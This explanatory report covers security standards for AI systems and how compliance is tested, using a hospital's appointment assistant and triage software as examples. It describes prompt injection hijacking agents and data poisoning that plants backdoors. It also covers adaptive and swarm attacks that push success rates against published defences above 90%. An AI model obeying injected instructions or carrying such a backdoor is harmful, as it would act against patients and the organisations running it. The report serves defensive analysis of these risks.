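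According to the outline, NIST staff start with the attacks in the AI 100-2 taxonomy, match them to controls in the catalogue, note which of those controls an organisation should already have, and adapt the controls to the use case. They assume that the organisation has implemented the moderate baseline, although NIST says it may revise this assumption. A small clinic without the baseline would have a lot to do before the overlay was much use.

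NIST worked through eleven sample controls. Five are already in the moderate baseline and six are additions, such as having developers analyse likely threats. NIST kept the wording of all eleven requirements and added an explanation of how each applies to AI. For one control, it also filled in a blank, suggesting that organisations scan for flaws at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals based on risk.

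This supports ENISA's view that old standards mainly need new guidance. But NIST calls the list incomplete and has asked whether the catalogue needs new controls. The sample also covers only predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants, and AI agents may need bigger changes.

The outline partly fills the gaps that ENISA found. One control NIST may add covers provenance, or where components come from. NIST also wants organisations to track data pipelines and model files as part of their configuration. For robustness, it suggests measuring how well a model resists known attacks and deploying it only if it meets the organisation's own quality metrics. Two hospitals could therefore follow the same overlay and accept very different models. *ISO/IEC 27090*, the guidance on threats to AI that was still at the preparatory stage when ENISA wrote, came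 out in October 2026.

### Identity for agents

Security teams designed access management for people who keep the same account for years. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), this approach fails for AI agents, which may exist only briefly, update themselves and act for many users at once.

In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project on how to identify AI agents and authorize what they do. NIST asked basic questions, such as whether an agent should have a fixed identity or a new one for each task, and how to issue and cancel its digital keys. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

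NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, draws on those comments and argues that early users of agents are repeating old mistakes. The simplest is sharing passwords. If a receptionist gives the assistant her password, the hospital's records will attribute the assistant's bookings to her. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

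Another old mistake is to give an agent a permanent key to a service. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. NIST recommends short-lived access tokens with narrow permissions, which existing standards support. With OAuth 2.0, for instance, a user can give a program limited access without revealing a password. One extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, makes a stolen token useless without the program's secret key. Another, Rich Authorization Requests, allows permissions as specific as "book one cardiology appointment for this patient" instead of "use the calendar".

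These methods work best inside an organisation. If a patient gives a personal AI agent their password for the hospital's website, the hospital may be unable to tell the agent from the patient. Standards groups are working on credentials for such agents, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

The Coalition for Secure AI would go further by tying an agent's short-lived identity to signatures of its current code and model, and checking them at every critical operation. If someone secretly replaced the assistant's model, the next check would fail. But an assistant hijacked by prompt injection would still pass every check, because a malicious message changes neither the code nor the model. A reader commenting on NIST's post similarly objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

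NIST has finished one related document, its September 2026 guidelines on protecting the digital tokens that programs use to prove their identity and permissions (NIST, 2026). The guidelines apply to online services generally and are useful for agents too. NIST's work on agents themselves has produced the concept paper and two blog posts, the second of which, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October. NIST plans further publications, but for now the hospital would have to piece together its own approach from general standards.

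### Least privilege and logging for the hospital's assistant

Least privilege carries over almost unchanged, and NIST's January outline already applies it to AI agents as well as people. But the hospital has to apply it more narrowly to AI. A receptionist can open every patient's record because anyone might call. The assistant, like the agent that reads referral letters, should be able to reach only the record and appointments of the patient whose message it is handling.

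If a hospital's AI assistant should open only one record, software outside the model has to enforce that limit, because a malicious message can override an instruction to the model. Even with the limit enforced, someone impersonating a patient could get the assistant to cancel that patient's operation.

Logging needs more adaptation. A conventional log records which account opened which file and when. Enterprise Security Tech describes a report warning that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments or steal data while its actions look legitimate in such logs. The assistant's log might show that it cancelled an appointment, which it is allowed to do, with no sign that anything was wrong.

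The hospital should therefore also log the message the assistant was handling, the documents it retrieved, the requests it sent to other programs, and the model version. An investigator could trace a suspicious cancellation to the message that caused it and look for similar messages to other patients' accounts. The log is also more useful if someone is responsible for acting on it. Enterprise Security Tech quotes a recommendation that every agent have a human owner who approves what it may do.

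### Where input checking fails

Some input checks work as before. The booking system can reject a date in the past or a clinic that doesn't exist, and it can keep database commands separate from data. These checks work because programmers know exactly what a valid date or command looks like.

The text of a patient's message has no such format. "Please send my test results to my new address" could come from a patient who has moved or from a thief. A filter can look for known attack phrases, but it can't reject every instruction, because patients write to the hospital to ask for things.

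In its outline, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers detect SQL injection. This makes sense for the predictive systems the outline covers, where sensor readings should not contain commands. For an assistant that reads ordinary language, the check would have the problem the NCSC described in its article on prompt injection. NIST will need a different approach in the reports on generative AI and agents.

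One option is to check the assistant's actions instead of the messages it receives. The assistant could be limited to filling in a form with the patient's number, the clinic, the date and the type of appointment. An ordinary program would then check that the number matches the sender's account and that the slot is free. The program wouldn't interpret the message, so clever wording couldn't affect its checks. But it couldn't detect a harmful request that passed those checks, and it wouldn't check the assistant's written replies, which could still contain private details or bad medical advice.

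The hospital could instead ask a person to approve every action. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking, and that attackers already exploit this by flooding users with login prompts. Suppose a clerk reviews 400 bookings a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. The clerk will see a malicious booking about once every 25 working days, and may well have stopped reading carefully by then. It would be better to require approval only for a few unusual actions, such as cancelling an operation.

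### What patching can and can't fix

The hospital can patch the assistant's server, website and software libraries as it would those of any other system. If a library has a faulty line of code, its developers correct the line and the hospital installs the new version. Anyone can then repeat the original attack to confirm that it no longer works.

As with poisoning, a weakness that a model learned from data has no faulty line of code to correct. Suppose the vendor fine-tuned the assistant on old messages in which patients who wrote "as agreed with the consultant" nearly always got an urgent appointment. The model learned to treat the phrase as proof of urgency, and people have discovered that they can use it to jump the queue.

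The vendor could pay to retrain the model without those messages, but other messages might produce the same habit. Fine-tuning the model on examples where the phrase makes no difference would probably weaken the habit without ruling it out. If the vendor blocked the phrase, people would write "the consultant promised me" instead. The hospital can't confirm a fix by repeating the original message, because a request that fails in one wording may still work in another. The most reliable remedy may be to take the decision away from the model by having the assistant check the record for a consultant's note before it offers an urgent slot.

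Any change to the model can also cause new problems. NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive AI system behaves, and wants organisations to assess the effects on the model as well as on security and privacy. The same problem arises if the company that hosts the assistant's language model updates it without asking the hospital. The hospital could require the vendor to stay on a fixed version until it has tested the new one, but it would then wait longer for any security improvements.

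Patching ordinary software has become harder too. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, more than twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. If one in a hundred of those flaws affected the hospital's software, its staff would have had to deal with more than 20 a week.

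Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to the same report. At that rate, they would be exploiting about 14 of the hospital's 1,000 flaws, which is manageable if the staff can identify them. To do that, the staff would need an accurate inventory of the assistant's components and up-to-date information on attacks, and they might still guess wrong about which flaw attackers will use next.

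Patching an AI system takes more work because an update to a machine-learning library can change a model's results. The hospital may then have to choose between leaving a known flaw unpatched and running an assistant it hasn't tested properly. It can test updates faster by keeping a few hundred sample messages, some harmless and some malicious, and running them through the assistant automatically after each update.

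## What do the security standards written for AI require?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The Act doesn't define that level, so providers have to learn it mostly from standards. Three documents specifically on AI security have appeared since December 2025: a baseline from ETSI, a draft from CEN and CENELEC, and guidance from ISO and IEC.

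### What Article 15 covers

The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page describes robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. This overlaps with cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that unintended changes in a model's outputs can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes, and that machine-learning research on robustness deals with both. The Act treats non-adversarial causes as a matter of robustness and adversarial ones as a matter of cybersecurity. For example, a hospital has a robustness problem if a clerk mistypes a patient's temperature and the triage software ranks the patient last, but a cybersecurity problem if an intruder changed the temperature on purpose. The patient's wait is the same in both cases, and a vendor that improves how its software handles implausible temperatures partly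 addresses both problems.

Article 15(5) deals with cybersecurity. In the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces, high-risk systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning, or tampering with the training data;
- model poisoning, or tampering with pre-trained components;
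- adversarial examples, also called model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The law firm Lewis Silkin complains that the Act does little to explain these terms. "Model flaws" is the vaguest, since a flaw is a weakness rather than an attack. Prompt injection is not on the list, although one could argue that it exploits a model flaw or is an input designed to cause a mistake.

The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". That provision doesn't name cybersecurity, so work on measuring it may get less encouragement.

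### When it applies

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. Article 15 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification. It will apply from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are, or are part of, a regulated product such as a medical device. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, and the triage software may also count as a medical device, so it could belong to both groups, and a cautious vendor would work to the earlier date.

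Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. One lawful sale exempts all later units of the same model, so a vendor that sold its triage software to one hospital in November 2027 could keep selling that design without meeting Article 15. If the system is intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030. The rule is understandable for products that people have already bought, but it gives vendors a reason to prefer small security fixes, because a fix that changed the design significantly would make the system subject to all the other requirements too.

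The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 15 where another product law gives equal protection. It removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, but AI in factory machines is supposed to get matching requirements under machinery law by August 2028.

### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

A provider may not need an AI security standard to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", roughly software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. Under Article 12 of that act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1*, a high-risk AI product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements.

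The provider's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act must also cover the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Otherwise a vendor could protect its servers, ignore data poisoning and still comply. The provider must demonstrate accuracy and robustness separately. The Omnibus repeats the rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it easier to notice.

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies only from December 11, 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman, which is nine days after the first group of high-risk systems has to comply. The first standard for the act, on generic principles, came out on November 18, 2026, and more than 30 others are still in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The act also excludes medical devices, so a vendor that sells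 its triage software as one can't use this route.

### prEN 18282, the draft for high-risk systems

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) is meant to support Article 15(5) directly. It leads a provider through a chain of steps, each of which has its own clause:

1. Determine the circumstances: what the system is for, which assets need protecting and how people will deploy it.
2. Identify the vulnerabilities that are specific to AI.
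3. Identify the threats that could exploit them.
4. Determine which of the resulting risks are relevant, and which the provider accepts.
5. Select and implement measures.

For the triage software, the chain might start with the vendor retraining the model every month on the hospital's records. Twelve clerks can edit those records and nobody reviews their edits, which is a vulnerability. Someone with a stolen password could exploit this vulnerability to push certain patients down the list. The vendor decides that this risk is too serious to accept and adds a second approval for edits.

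An assessor can trace each measure back to a reason and judge whether the reason is good. The first step is the weak point. If the vendor forgot that the hospital's records feed into the monthly training, it might never consider poisoned records in the later steps. An annex on AI-specific assets should make this less likely, and it is the only annex providers must follow. The annex on organisational controls, such as including AI in the company's security management, is a recommendation.

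The clause on measures has 25 headings, one for each combination of the Act's five threats and five responses. The draft defines "control" more narrowly than security specialists usually do, as a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time.

The draft covers generative AI under a separate heading that isn't divided into the five responses. This section starts on page 35 and the next clause starts on page 36, so it can't be much more than a page long. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but a page is very little for an attack that may never have a complete remedy. The section is probably this short because prompt injection isn't on the Act's list.

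Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", providers can use another measure if they justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because some defences are still experimental. However, two providers could conform with quite different protection, and the strength of that protection depends a lot on how critically someone reviews the justification.

### What happened to the draft

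The public enquiry on prEN 18282 ran from May 15 to mid-July 2026. The Lithuanian standards body LSD's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives July 14 as the last day, while its German counterpart DIN (2026) gives July 15. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result by early December.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, errors pointed out in June 2026 could remain in the first edition, including the note that ties cybersecurity risk to harm to an organisation. LSD's page still lists a formal vote among the stages.

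After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission has to compare it with the law before citing it. One AI Act standard has passed this check so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first to appear, and Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to July 12, 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to October 14. If prEN 18282 also took three months, CEN and CENELEC would have to publish it by early September 2027 for providers to have a presumption of conformity when Article 15 starts to apply. Providers would also want time to redesign their products.

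Outsiders have had trouble following this work. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked in November to be more open about how the standards are developed.

### EN 304 223, a baseline for all AI systems

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also called EN 304 223, is a finished standard. It applies to AI systems in general, apart from those that academics build only for research and won't deploy. It has 13 principles in five phases:

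| Phase | Principles | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | Staff training, designing for security, assessing threats, human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5–9 | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing |
| Secure deployment | 10 | Communication with users and others affected |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | Updates and monitoring |
| Secure end of life | 13 | Disposal of data and models |

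ETSI assigns nearly all the principles to specific roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy or maintain it, and data custodians control data permissions and keep the data intact. One organisation can have several roles. For the hospital's appointment assistant, the company that trained the language model and the vendor that built the assistant are both developers. The hospital is the system operator and a data custodian for its patient records. Assigning roles helps clarify who should fix a flaw, because each party can look up its own duties.

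The principles contain 72 provisions. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation can ignore and still conform. By a simple count, 49 provisions contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". For instance, developers and system operators have to repeat the evaluations of any released model they plan to use, but it is only a recommendation that they "should use independent security testers". A vendor could therefore conform even if only its own staff had tested the security of its product. Four of the five provisions on human responsibility and three of the four on monitoring are only recommendations.

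Requirements worded as "shall" can also be hard to apply. ETSI requires systems to be designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but doesn't specify which attacks or how often a system must withstand them. No current language model could meet this requirement if it were taken literally. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Operators weigh cost among other considerations and choose safeguards "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". This again reflects the older view of risk, even where the danger is to patients.

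### Where the ETSI standard came from

EN 304 223 grew out of British policy. In November 2023, the UK's NCSC and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, together with agencies from other countries, published guidelines for secure AI development that covered design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. In January 2025, the UK government turned similar advice into a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles, including one on disposing of data and models, and said it would submit the code to ETSI.

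ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and followed it with the European standard after a national approval procedure from September to December. Seven of the standard's 13 principles still list the 2023 guidelines as a reference, and its definition of end-users still refers to expectations that "the voluntary Code" has placed on developers.

The new status gives the text more weight, because national standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. But its foreword, unlike that of prEN 18282, mentions no request from the Commission, and ETSI cites the AI Act only as background. Conforming to it gives a provider no presumption of conformity with Article 15. Europe may therefore soon have two standards on AI security, and the broader one would not give providers that presumption.

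### ISO/IEC 27090, guidance without requirements

ISO/IEC 27090 sets no requirements, and neither does ISO/IEC 27091, its planned counterpart on privacy. ISO/IEC 27090 is for organisations of every size that develop or use AI, and it is meant to help them understand what attacks can do and how to detect and mitigate them. It was published on October 14, 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026).

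According to the specialist website page *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, explaining how the threat works, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they affect. One clause covers how mitigations interact with threats and with each other, which could be useful because a defence against one attack can make another easier. For example, a vendor that provides detailed confidence scores to help doctors spot errors also gives an attacker more information for membership inference.

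The same page criticizes the standard's point of view, saying that ISO/IEC 27090 addresses attacks that concern the owner of an AI system rather than threats to users or third parties, and that it largely disregards accidents and insiders.

### One threat in each document

The documents disagree on what counts as data poisoning. Article 15(5) and ETSI limit it to training data. CEN and CENELEC adapted their definition from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090 and included data that a system retrieves while in use. For example, if someone planted a false dosage guideline in the documents that a hospital's chatbot searches, the chatbot could give dangerous advice even though its training data was unchanged. CEN and CENELEC's definition covers this attack, but ETSI's doesn't.

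ETSI's provisions are specific enough to follow. ETSI requires developers, data custodians and system operators to check and clean data, and to do so again when they revise a model in response to feedback or continuous learning. Developers that let customers reach a model through an interface must protect it, for instance with limits that stop an attacker from poisoning the model rapidly. If they train on public data, they must document how they got the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI recommends that they record at least the source, such as each page's web address, and when they collected it. It explains that discovery of poisoned data is "likely to occur after training (if at all)".

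In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If a developer's checks remove 99% of planted pages, an attacker would have to plant about 25,000 to get 250 through. The checks would make the attack harder but not impossible, and ETSI sets no minimum for how effective they must be.

Suppose a researcher publishes the addresses of 250 malicious pages. A developer that recorded addresses and dates can find out within hours whether it trained on them. A developer that recorded only "public web pages, collected in 2026" can't find out, but it could still argue that it met the requirement, because recording addresses is only recommended. Neither developer has to retrain the model, because ETSI requires security updates "where possible" and contingency plans for when they aren't.

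prEN 18282 divides the problem differently. The following examples are invented, but they show what a vendor might enter under the five responses if someone altered patient records with a stolen password:

| Response | Possible measure for the triage software |
|---|---|
| Prevent | A second person approves edits to records that the vendor will train on |
| Detect | The vendor compares each month's records with earlier months |
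| Respond | The hospital goes back to the last version trained before the edits |
| Resolve | The vendor restores the records and retrains the model |
| Control | A nurse sees every patient within 15 minutes, whatever the ranking |

A vendor that followed these rows would have plans for both before and after an attack. A vendor could comply with ETSI's standard while doing much less of what the middle of the table covers, because the standard recommends but does not require analysing logs for signs of poisoning and making sure that a "known good state" can be restored.

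The draft treats model poisoning separately, which matters to any vendor that builds on another company's model and can't inspect its training data. The European Union's Omnibus helps such vendors a little. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing on what information and technical access it will give the system's provider, and it now risks a fine if it doesn't. This applies to general-purpose models even if they are free and open-source.

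Side by side, the duties look like this:

| Document | What a developer has to do about data poisoning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(5) | Have measures of all five kinds, where appropriate | Law, applies from December 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Work through the chain, choose measures or justify alternatives, and document them | Draft |
| EN 304 223 | Check data, protect interfaces, and document public training data | Published, voluntary |
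| ISO/IEC 27090 | Nothing, but it can read about a page of advice | Published guidance |

### Linked standards or a single baseline?

CEN and CENELEC limited prEN 18282 to security problems specific to AI and left the rest to other standards. ETSI covered everything from staff training to deleting old models in one document. This choice of scope affects how much detail a standard can give. CEN-CENELEC's clause on measures alone takes up about 12 pages, while all 72 of ETSI's provisions fit on six.

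A narrow standard makes sense because experts in data poisoning don't have to rewrite the rules for passwords, and a company that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't have to prove the same things twice. The committee can also revise the AI part when attacks change without reopening the rest. A single baseline would either repeat existing security standards or, like ETSI's, set out only principles.

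But a narrow standard is not enough if the other standards are missing or the provider ignores them. Most of the known victims of attacks on AI companies in 2026 were hit by stolen credentials, break-ins and tampered software, which prEN 18282 doesn't cover. The draft says that conventional security requirements "remain applicable", but it has no normative references, so a provider doesn't have to follow any other standard to conform. A vendor that carefully defends its model against poisoning could therefore conform even if it keeps the model on a server with a default password.

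The vendor would still be breaking the law. Article 15(5) covers attacks that exploit "system vulnerabilities" in general, and under a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should take the underlying computer infrastructure into account as appropriate. But prEN 18282 would give no presumption of conformity for conventional security, so the provider would have to demonstrate it in some other way. The obvious way is through the Cyber Resilience Act, though that Act excludes some products, such as medical devices.

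A baseline is also easier to use. A hospital's only security officer can read six pages and ask a vendor about each provision, but can't easily work out which of a dozen linked standards the hospital needs. Some general safeguards also work against AI attacks that a standard's provisions don't name. For example, ETSI's provisions require developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. This limits the damage from prompt injection more reliably than most filters, although prompt injection appears only in the introduction.

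For high-risk systems, the linked design seems better in principle, though the links would have to be binding. An assessor can't learn much from six pages of principles about whether a defence against poisoning is adequate. CEN and CENELEC could make a conventional security standard a normative reference in prEN 18282, so that conforming to prEN 18282 would require conforming to that standard too. But the Commission would probably have to check both texts against the AI Act, which could delay prEN 18282 further. For all other systems, such as appointment assistants and office chatbots, ETSI's baseline is more useful, and a company could adopt it today.

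### What falls between the documents

Providers need linked standards to be ready at about the same time. The risks that a provider identifies under prEN 18282 are supposed to feed into its wider risk management. That is covered by another draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which was sent out for enquiry in the same month. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development, along with drafts on logging, human oversight, bias and datasets. If one is published a year after the others, providers will have to work out the missing part themselves.

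Separate documents can also cover different causes of the same problem. A clerk who mislabels 300 records by accident does the same damage to a model as an attacker who does it deliberately, but the draft on datasets covers the accident and the draft on cybersecurity covers the attack. A vendor that checks for attacks by looking for suspicious logins might never notice the clerk's errors, whereas a single check on the labels would catch both.

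It is less clear whether the standards cover insiders. CEN-CENELEC's definition of cybersecurity for AI systems concerns "malicious third parties", and an engineer at the vendor who plants a backdoor isn't obviously a third party. ISO/IEC 27090 apparently says little about insiders either. ETSI's standard doesn't discuss them, but it offers more protection because it calls for separate development environments, minimal access rights and a record of changes, which hinder any attacker, including an employee.

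Privacy is the largest gap in these standards. prEN 18282 covers part of it under confidentiality attacks, which include membership inference, model inversion and model extraction, but its definitions don't cover a vendor that looks for pregnant patients in records it may lawfully see. None of the drafts in Portail Qualité's list has privacy or data protection in its title. The European Union's Omnibus confirms that data protection law still applies alongside the AI Act, so the GDPR still binds the vendor, but no AI Act standard sets out what it should do.

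ETSI goes a little further. It requires data custodians to make sure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data, and operators to tell end-users where and how their data will be used. But patients ranked by the triage software don't use it, so they aren't end-users. ETSI defines another group, "affected entities", as individuals and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their outputs. This is probably a drafting slip, but taken literally it excludes these patients, who are directly affected, and leaves them with no role in the standard.

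## How is compliance tested, and does it make systems safer?

Either the vendor or an outside body can give a verdict of "compliant". Both may examine how the vendor works or test a particular version of its software by attacking it. A hospital that reads "compliant" in a brochure needs to know who checked and what they examined. Researchers know much more about whether ordinary security checks make patients safer than about whether AI checks do.

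### Who checks, and what they look at

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of most systems that are high-risk because of their use, including emergency triage, assess their own compliance. They follow a set procedure and sign a declaration for which they are legally responsible. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems and products such as medical devices. Biometrics providers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, so if prEN 18282 is long delayed, some of them may have to use a notified body.

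Self-declaration is cheap, and the vendor knows its software better than anyone, but the vendor also decides how hard to attack its own product during testing. An outside assessor has less reason to be lenient, although the vendor usually chooses and pays the assessor.

The assessor also needs access to the data. The British standards body BSI, which carries out such assessments itself, says in a position paper that under the text of the Omnibus, notified bodies would no longer be allowed to review or test the datasets behind AI in products such as medical devices. An assessor could then read the vendor's account of its defences against data poisoning but couldn't look for poisoned records.

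The four usual kinds of verdict cover different things:

| Verdict | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The requirements, as the provider judges them | Anyone else's view of the evidence |
| Third-party assessment | The same requirements, as an outsider judges them | Whatever the assessor can't see or has no time to test |
| Management-system certificate | How an organisation handles risk, within a stated scope | Whether a given model resists an attack |
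| Product evaluation | One version in one configuration, against chosen attacks | Later versions, other configurations and other attacks |

A vendor can hold several of these at once. It might have an outside certificate for its management system but only a self-declaration for its product, and its marketing will probably feature the certificate.

Companies are starting to sell more specific assessments of AI. In October 2026, BSI launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

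### What the standards ask testers to do

EN 304 223, ETSI's baseline standard, requires developers to test everything they release as part of a security assessment, and system operators to test again before deployment with the developers' help. The standard doesn't specify the tests or set a pass mark. A companion document, ETSI's TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to evaluate a system against the baseline, but it was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. Without a shared method, assessors could disagree about whether a chatbot can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". One might accept it because it resists a list of old attacks, while another might reject it after spending an afternoon trying new ones.

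The draft prEN 18282 from CEN-CENELEC has a clause of about three pages on testing, with headings for several kinds of test. For the triage software, they might work like this:

- Poisoning resistance: the tester adds altered records to a copy of the training data and checks whether the vendor notices, and whether the ranking shifts if it doesn't.
- Adversarial testing: the tester searches for small changes to a patient's data that push an urgent case down the list.
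- Confidentiality: the tester tries membership inference and model extraction.
- Red-team testing: a group acting as attackers combines several steps, such as stealing a clerk's password and then editing records.

A heading under adversarial testing covers assumptions about what the attacker knows, which could include whether they have a copy of the model. No heading mentions how much time or money the attacker has.

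The last heading in the clause, "Acceptance criteria", shares a page with four others, which leaves little room for a separate threshold for each kind of attack. If providers set their own thresholds, one could accept an attack success rate of 1% and another 20%, and both could conform.

### What can 300 failed attacks prove?

Suppose a tester sends the triage software 300 malicious referral letters and none of them changes a ranking. As with the 300 letters checked for leaked diagnoses, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, or 1,000 successes in 100,000 attempts. When no attempt succeeds, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a success. If one of the 300 letters works, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

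The calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent draws from the attacks the software will face. Three hundred rewordings of ten basic attacks provide much weaker evidence than 300 different attacks would. A real attacker can also use a method that isn't in the sample, and then the 1% limit doesn't apply.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test with no failures should change someone's estimate of a model's failure rate. If a hospital thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, 520 prompts without a failure should lower its estimate of the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that chance only to about 44%, while one failure in the 520 prompts would raise it from 50% to about 61%.

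Tests that find no failures are therefore good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. Kaur calculates that when two possible failure rates are both below roughly 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure couldn't halve the odds that a model has the higher rate rather than the lower one.

A better attacker provides more evidence than a longer list of prompts. If a team breaks into nine out of ten weak systems but only one in ten strong ones, its failure against the triage software lowers the odds that the software is weak by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed list of prompts with a failure rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. But a team that breaks into nine out of ten systems of both kinds provides no evidence when it fails, because it is equally likely to fail against either kind. A vendor that reports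 hiring expert attackers should also report how they did against other systems.

### How much do results depend on the attacker?

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, measured how often attackers could hijack AI agents. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent reads emails and files that may contain hidden instructions. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then used some of the tasks to design new attacks for this model and tried them on other tasks. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

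Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been far harder than the average suggests. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately because sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files are very different outcomes.

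*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's own rules. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks that weren't designed for their defence. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used attacks that adapted to each defence, and most of the success rates rose above 90%. The rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%.

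Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of the tests, people collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The researchers didn't much limit the computing power their attackers could use, so these results show that the defences can be broken, but not how little computing power this takes.

A larger contest used newer models and no added defences. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts (about one in 200) for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action to trigger, which made their task easier than most real attacks. But the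 rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, and new successes kept coming at a steady pace.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks from this contest still worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker from teams of AI agents that share notes and work on an attack together. The most robust model they tested resisted in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 tries, but in only 66% when it had the most tries.

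Real products may do better than 66%. The attacker's goals in this experiment were mostly harmless, such as making a tutoring assistant record someone's vital signs, and a model that obeys such a request might still refuse to steal data. Google also switched off the protections that its products have outside the model.

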